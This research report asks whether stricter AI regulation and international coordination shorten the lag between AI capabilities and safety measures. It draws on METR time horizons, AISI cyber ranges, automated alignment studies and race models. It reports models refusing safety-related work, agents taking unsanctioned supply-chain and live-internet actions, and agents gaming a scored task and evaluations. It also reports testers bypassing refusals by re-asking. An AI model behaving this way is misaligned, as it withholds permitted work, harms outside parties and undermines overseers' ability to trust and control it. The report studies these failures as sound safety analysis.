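# Do stricter rules and international coordination help AI safety measures keep pace with capabilities?

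## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety measures are the tests, safeguards, monitoring and working practices that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems and have largely decided for themselves which safety measures to use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that managing AI risk was still mostly voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. It also notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

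Many people expect that if governments regulate AI lightly and cooperate weakly, safety measures will fall further behind what AI systems can do. Wray (2026) expressed the worry behind this forecast in a Newsweek article, *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, arguing that safety too often becomes urgent only after something has gone wrong. Expert opinion is more mixed. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of specialists in European AI policy on how likely and how desirable various futures were. Most of the panel thought strong global governance of AI highly desirable but considerably less probable. One panellist, however, called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

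### What the forecast asserts

The claim has three parts, and some can be true while others are false. The first is that lighter domestic rules make the delay between a new capability and an adequate safety measure longer than stricter rules would. The second is that weaker coordination between states also lengthens the delay. The third, which is implied, is that the two effects add up.

Each claim compares two scenarios, only one of which will ever occur. A delay that grows under light rules does not confirm the forecast, because it might have grown just as fast under strict ones. Wray cites a count of documented AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The rise is worrying, but it does not show how a stricter law would have affected the count.

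The arithmetic deserves an exact statement. Write *L*(rules, coordination) for the length of the delay. The effects add up only if

*L*(light, weak) − *L*(strict, weak) = *L*(light, strong) − *L*(strict, strong).

In words, stricter rules must produce the same reduction whether or not other countries cooperate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and tests two domestic rules: a monthly cap on catastrophic risk and a requirement that laboratories do their research with older models. When the follower kept racing, both rules lowered the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems but raised it for the world as a whole, because they slowed the leader late in the period, when the follower could draw level at a high level of capability. Gan assumed the inputs, and the model tracks the risk of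 catastrophe, not delay. Still, it shows how a rule that helps when others cooperate could hurt when they do not. In that case the effects of stricter rules and of coordination interact, and nobody can estimate either one alone.

### Capabilities, safety measures and the lag between them

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or explaining laboratory procedures. Researchers usually measure capabilities with tests, or by the length of task a system can complete. A safety measure is anything that reduces harm from the system, including tests that reveal dangers and emergency plans that limit damage. The term is therefore broader than "safeguard", which Bengio and colleagues define as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

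The safety lag is the time between the appearance of a capability and the day an adequate safety measure for it is in place. Its length depends on when the capability is considered to have appeared. In 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The lag was zero if measured from public release, but if it is measured from when a model first had the ability inside the company, there was a gap whose length outsiders do not know. The lag also depends on what counts as adequate. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes extract harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Even if a company makes its own product safe, another developer may publish the weights of a similar model, the learned numbers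 that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download that model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it.

The safety lag differs from the "pacing problem", an older idea that oversight moves more slowly than technology. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces that idea to Collingridge in 1980 and Marchant and colleagues in 2011. Safety measures can arrive quickly even when law is slow, if companies adopt them without being required to. A legislature can also act early and still face a long safety lag, if it requires a protection that no engineer yet knows how to build.

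Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable models of their time. Many publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks consist of if-then promises to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, for instance, includes threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might misuse the model. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

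### What makes a rule strict

The strictness of a regulation depends on at least four things: whom it covers, how much it requires of them, how well the authorities enforce it, and how severe the penalties are for a breach. The labels "strict" and "light" combine these into a single scale, but the four can differ within one statute, as they do in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

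- **Coverage** is narrow. The law applies to developers of models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.
- **Demand** is modest. A covered company must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but the law sets no level of safety that the framework has to reach. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach".
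- **Enforcement** rests with one office, since only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.
- **Penalty** tops out at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the main duties.

Each of these parts tends to have little effect without the others. A demanding standard that no one enforces has about as much effect as no standard, and a heavy fine changes little if the duty behind it requires almost nothing.

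Counting laws is a poor way to measure stringency, because jurisdictions that cover many topics can look well regulated even when few of their rules are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews each provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union placed a binding duty to evaluate on the company that builds the model.

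Graded scales work better. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes between strategy papers that create no obligations, soft tools such as conditions on government purchasing, and statutes with strong enforcement powers. But even a good grade describes the rule, not its effect. UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the findings of a United Nations panel, counts more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and notes that people rarely test whether they work. The essay *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* suggests things one might track instead, such as how fast an agency investigates and whether it has enough staff.

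### What countries can coordinate

International coordination also covers several activities, which differ a good deal in what they ask of a government.

Shared science is the least demanding kind of international cooperation. Governments agree on a common account of what AI can do and what the dangers are, as they did in commissioning the *International AI Safety Report*. Shared standards require more. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes jointly built testing platforms and benchmark datasets, and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's rules as equivalent to its own. Both kinds of cooperation could shorten the lag behind capabilities by making safety measures quicker to develop and easier to adopt.

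Under mutual limits, states agree to delay capabilities, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. Each state then has a motive to cheat, so the limit is only as good as its verification. In one plan that Gan examines, the United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train new models only at audited sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a smaller first step, in which the two countries would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and give updates on the capabilities of systems still inside their laboratories.

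Membership of international bodies is a poor measure of coordination. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), most of the countries it assessed take part in international mechanisms, but routine information sharing and joint exercises remain clearly insufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the effect of coordination depends on participation, implementation, and whether the arrangement covers the actors and activities that create the hazard. A treaty signed by every country except the two with frontier developers could have wide participation and still leave out the actors that matter most. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations as drawbacks of coordination. Long negotiations could also make safety measures fall further behind capabilities.

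### How a rule reaches the lag

The lag is the time between when a capability appears and when an adequate safety measure for it is ready. Rules affect the lag only indirectly, by changing how a developer uses its people, money and computing power. Those choices determine how much safety work the developer does and how fast its capabilities advance. A rule can therefore shorten the lag by getting the safety measure ready sooner, delaying the capability, or both.

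*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models this chain. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the unregulated scenario, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to serving customers. The rules in the model affect different parts of this division.

| Rule | Safety research | Capability research |
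|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | Rises | Keeps its share |
| Research only with models some months old | No direct change | Slows |
| Minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety | Rises from 5 to at least 25 percent | Falls from 50 to at most 5 percent |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | Rises from 5 to 55 percent | Stops |
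| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | Stops | Stops |

The word "pause" can be misleading. The rule in the last row delays new capabilities, but it also halts the dedicated research that is supposed to use the extra time.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from safety effort to safety, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces danger. In Gan's scenario, the final model is about 57 times more dangerous than the rule allows, so the laboratory must halve the danger nearly six times. With all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take about 34 months. The scenario allows only 30, so the rule would fail even if the laboratory fully complied. These figures rest on one group's judgments about the future,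 but in any scenario the result depends on how productive safety research is, so a rule that doubles safety effort need not halve the lag.

Enforcement is also difficult because an inspector has to tell safety research from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that an audit would also need to check whether the safety work advances capability. If it does, a rule that brings the second date forward may also bring the first forward.

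### Three hypotheses and a reverse path

The argument that rules help starts from incentives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a faulty system falls on other people. A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. If this is right, safety measures should improve soon after a rule takes effect, they should improve more at companies the rule covers than at similar companies it doesn't, and the improvement should appear in tests of the systems themselves. SB 53's revenue threshold allows one such comparison, between developers just above $500 million and those just below it. The comparison would be rough because few developers are near the threshold.

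*Rules change little.* Legislators often write down what the leading companies already do. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. The bottleneck may also be scientific, since a legal duty to protect the public can't produce a protection that researchers have not invented. If this view is right, covered and uncovered companies would follow the same path before and after the law, and companies would produce more documents without improving their results on safety tests. A finding of no effect needs careful interpretation, however, because a good rule that nobody enforced would produce the same evidence.

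*Rules harm.* *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that development moves to countries with weaker oversight. A rule can also become outdated and misdirect effort. For example, some current rules apply only to models above a threshold of training computation, but developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computation when it runs. Signs of harm would include frontier projects moving abroad, less careful rivals reaching a capability first, and safety staff shifting from research to paperwork. The test has to use the worldwide lag, because the lag could shrink in the country with the rule and grow everywhere else.

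All three can be right about different rules. A duty to report incidents and a cap on training computation are both regulation but have little else in common, so whether one works is weak evidence about whether the other does.

A lag in safety measures can also lead to stricter rules. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. *From AGI to ASI* similarly cites evidence that salient harms make people more willing to give up some capability growth for lower risk. If incidents cause rules, strict rules will tend to appear where and when the lag is already long. A simple comparison would then make regulation look useless or harmful even if every rule worked. Such a comparison can also make rules look more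 effective than they are, because strong research institutes may lead a country to adopt both strict rules and good safety measures.

The order of events helps somewhat to tell these paths apart. If reverse causation is at work, bills should cluster after well-publicised failures, and the lag should have been growing before the rule arrived. The most informative cases are rules whose timing had little to do with the state of AI safety, for instance because a change of government or a court decision set the date. If the lag shortens after such a rule, earlier incidents are a much less likely explanation.

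## Measuring how far safety measures trail capabilities

Researchers have no standard way to measure how far safety measures trail capabilities. They test the two separately, on scales that can't be converted into each other, and they have far more results for capabilities. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, a yearly survey of the field, found that developers report few results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

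### How researchers measure capabilities

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and does not mean, as people commonly assume, that the model works alone for two hours. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

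In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. For example, timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

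The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR's analysis treats the human completion times as exact, although some are based on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added that uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

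A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The 3.6-month figure is therefore best read as the pace for checkable technical work, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

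Among capability measures, those in cybersecurity come closest to measuring a danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. By December two models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6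 Sol failed every time.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, but not much about what a member of the public could do with them. It also shows how quickly a test can become obsolete. AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

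### How researchers measure safety

Researchers can test a safety measure by trying to defeat it. AISI's testers do this with safeguards against misuse, and their trend data suggest that experts need longer to break the safeguards on some newer models, although they still succeed. This is progress, but researchers can't subtract it from a time horizon to measure the gap, because the time an attacker needs to get past a filter and the time a programmer needs to finish a task are different quantities.

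Researchers can also test how models behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety-related work. Refusal is much less alarming than sabotage, but it could still slow the research meant to help safety measures catch up with capabilities.

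More capable models do not automatically behave better. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

Other safety scores do rise with capability. A model that knows more makes fewer factual errors, so its score on a truthfulness test can improve without anyone doing safety work. If researchers used such scores to measure safety, it would almost automatically appear to keep pace with capabilities. A better method is to apply a safety measure to one model and compare the results before and after.

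Even a well-chosen test may now mislead. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good result is therefore weaker evidence that a safety measure works. A developer could record the measure as ready too early, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

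Incident counts don't rely on artificial tests, but they can rise because AI is used more widely or because journalists and companies report more of what happens. The rise that Wray cites, which the *AI Index* also records, may partly reflect wider use of AI in 2025. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a single test, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A database might count this as one incident or as ten, and would have no record of it if AISI had not disclosed it.

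Response time is a more useful number because it describes a safety measure in use. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but that figure excludes any time the agents were active before discovery.

### The arithmetic of the lag

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and an adequate safety measure arrives *L* months after some starting level. By then the capability has grown by a factor of

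2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models' horizons double about 3.3 times (12 ÷ 3.6) during a one-year lag, growing roughly tenfold. A safety measure designed for models with a one-hour horizon would arrive when models have a horizon of about ten hours.

| Doubling time (*d*) | Lag (*L*) | Growth before the safety measure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | about 10-fold |
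| 3.6 months | 4 months | about 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4-fold |
| 10.8 months | 12 months | about 2.2-fold |

Growth during the lag depends only on the ratio *L*/*d*, so cutting the lag to a third has the same effect as tripling the doubling time. The two are unlikely to be equally feasible. Slowing alone would have to lengthen the doubling time to 10.8 months to do as much as cutting the lag from twelve months to four. That is slower than the field's long-run average, since METR (2026) put the average doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, or six and a half months. A modest slowdown would still help. With a twelve-month lag, a doubling time of six months would reduce growth during the lag from tenfold to fourfold.

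An important limitation of the formula is that a time horizon does not measure danger. A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous, because danger also depends on who uses the model, what it can reach and how well the target is defended. A long horizon in software engineering is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different increases in task difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five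 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An old doubling of the time horizon may represent quite a different amount of progress from a recent one.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but some capabilities arrive in jumps. The success rate on AISI's hardest range rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. For jumps like this, whether defenders were ready before the first model crossed the threshold matters more than how much capabilities grew during the lag.

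### Whether safety research is speeding up too

The calculation treats *L* as fixed, but AI could shorten it by doing safety research. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten known alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what its developers intend, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general capability. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents.

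They then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150. But the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

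Developers will need to use weaker models to align stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If this holds for later models, alignment work on known failures could take only days.

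Safety as a whole would not necessarily keep pace. The agents need a score to raise, and a failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days on end, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" for this reason.

The agents also depend on someone choosing the right problem, and AI is much weaker at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third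 scored below it.

AI shows the same weakness outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. AI agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Of these findings, this one matters most for safety, because automated safety researchers need the scores that evaluations supply.

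Poor judgement could also hide the lag. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI-produced safety research might look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI agents notice. Developers would then believe they had an adequate safety measure when they did not, and the lag would be recorded as over while it continued.

Meanwhile AI is speeding up work on capabilities. METR examined this inside Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,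 so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If the estimate is right, safety research has to become twice as fast to keep *L*/*d* where it was.

### Different risks have different lags

A single figure for the safety lag would hide large differences between risks. For misuse, society's defences often have to be ready before open-weight models, which can be downloaded, catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that takes. On its cyber tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A defence that takes eight months to put in place might have been ready in time under the earlier gap but would now be late.

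AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it comes from only a few ranges. The comparison also covers only cyber abilities. The open models' own safeguards offered little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Security differs because the safety measures belong to thousands of organisations that don't build AI. They have to update software, limit access and watch for intruders. These measures can also become inadequate as models improve. Zero Energy followed many recommended defensive practices, but two models still broke into it. A company with a similar network might have been adequately protected in the spring but not by December. Active defenders could still make a difference, but AISI's ranges do not include them.

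Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they struggle to stop it, can be a danger before the model is released. AISI's July incident happened during testing, when the agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. The lag for this risk should therefore be measured from the model's first use, even in a tester's laboratory, rather than from its release.

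In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. On this view, safety measures extend beyond what developers do to include a bank's ability to detect AI-assisted fraud or a hospital's ability to keep working through a cyberattack. Including them is sensible because such defences work whichever model an attacker uses, even one with no safeguards.

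Counting resilience adds many useful safety measures, but it makes the lag harder to measure because some of them take very long to put in place. Most organisations adopt AI slowly, which gives them time to prepare for its ordinary effects, but attackers don't have to wait for them. The fastest successful attack on Zero Energy took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in model usage, while replacing a hospital's old computer systems can take years.

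### Whether the lag is growing

Whether safety measures are keeping pace depends on whether their lag behind capabilities is measured in months or in capability growth. With a constant twelve-month lag, capability would grow nearly fourfold before the safety measure arrived, at METR's average doubling time since 2019. It would grow about sevenfold at the faster pace METR measured for the years since 2023, about 131 days per doubling, and about tenfold at the latest pace. METR based these estimates on different periods and task sets, so the exact increases are uncertain. Still, to keep that growth below fourfold at the latest pace, developers would have had to cut the lag from twelve months to less than seven.

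No published data series shows whether safety measures have kept pace with capabilities. The evidence for a widening gap is strongest in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The time to prepare before open models catch up has shrunk over a similar period. The lag may be getting shorter for alignment failures that researchers can already measure, since AI agents now find promising fixes within hours, but nobody knows whether it is getting shorter for failures without a good test.

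Better dates would help more than better benchmarks in measuring how far safety measures trail capabilities. For each risk, someone would need to record when a model first showed the dangerous ability and when a safety measure first withstood independent attempts to defeat it. AISI and METR can supply parts of that record, but often only the developer knows when the ability first appeared.

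## How competition between developers affects speed and safety

Competition can lengthen the safety lag. A developer that fears losing to a rival may delay safety work, so protections arrive later, and may put more into capability research, so dangerous abilities arrive sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also leaves AI systems at any given level of capability less time to help with safety research, because a stronger model soon replaces each new one.

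Most work on competitive pressures between developers uses mathematical models. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether real companies behave that way.

### The original race model

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its *s* is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

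Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

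*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution, while five teams run a 60 percent risk. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for five teams to 20 percent.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

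Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took few chances. Researchers also dispute the finding that revealing teams' capabilities raises the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduced risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guaranteed a win.

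### How Gan models the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how safe to be, but the model doesn't include time, so it can't show how long a race lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how fast developers choose to go. The race runs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

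Like the laboratory in Gan's model described earlier, each developer divides its computing power among safety, capability research and customers, but the safety share is fixed at 5 percent. The developer chooses its research share once, at the start, and the rest goes to customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

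The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as loss of control occurs. The hazard rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been. A developer that delays therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous levels, but dangerous AI models are also in use for more months. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a total of 1.39, for example, gives a probability of 75 percent.

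Developers also compete for commercial leadership. Finishing early makes a developer more likely to win it but doesn't guarantee it. With three developers, one that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three finish together. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

Gan then asks when a developer would accept one more month of delay. The answer depends on five quantities:

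- *V*, the value of a month: how much total hazard the industry avoids if every developer takes one more month
- *N*, the number of developers
- *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of waiting a month for a payoff
- *κ*, the strength of the contest: each month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e<sup>*κ*</sup>
- *π*, the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain at the end

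A developer that slows down alone avoids only *V*/*N* of hazard, because its own models produce one *N*th of the total. In return it gives up *r* by waiting and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* in lost chances of the prize. It stops slowing when the two sides are equal:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing condition,

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, they all slow down together and none falls behind the others. The delay then avoids all of *V*, and the condition becomes *V* = *r*.

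With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing condition works out as

*V* = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

A racing developer therefore accepts another month only if it would lower the industry's total hazard by at least 0.0825. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, one thirty-third as much.

### What a common rule changes

Developers who race each other finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A rule that applies to all of them extends the time to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 percent.

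| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three race, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

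The first row of the table is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that three racing developers would pick the 50 percent research share assumed for full speed. The model's contribution is how the other rows compare with the first.

Realistic rules would achieve less than the headline comparison suggests. The best common rule nearly stops capability research for more than five years. A rule that can delay the finish by no more than a year achieves about 40 percent of the reduction. Even the strictest rule is best only for the developers' joint profits, since Gan leaves out gains to consumers and losses to everyone else.

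Developers race because each hopes to win the prize and each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Removing the effect of speed on the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers keep competing for the prize but count all the hazard their own research adds, the research share falls to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. The two forces multiply each other, so the share of the gap due to competition for the prize depends on which force one removes first. Averaged over both orders, that share is about 65 percent.

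Openness could lead developers to choose the same pace as they would under a common rule, because none could get ahead if all of them published their capability findings immediately. Actual publication falls well short of this, because companies delay it and keep some research private. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which this version of the model omits.

### Acting alone and spending more on safety

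One developer restricting its research alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If a single developer cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. A milder cut to 10 percent lowers the probability to 68 percent if one developer makes it alone and to 52 percent if all three do.

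How rivals respond when one developer slows down depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, they don't react to a very small slowdown, but with a smaller prize they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a more hopeful result in a model where companies divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully. In both models, a unilateral promise has some value, but how much depends on whether rivals believe it and how much they gain by breaking away.

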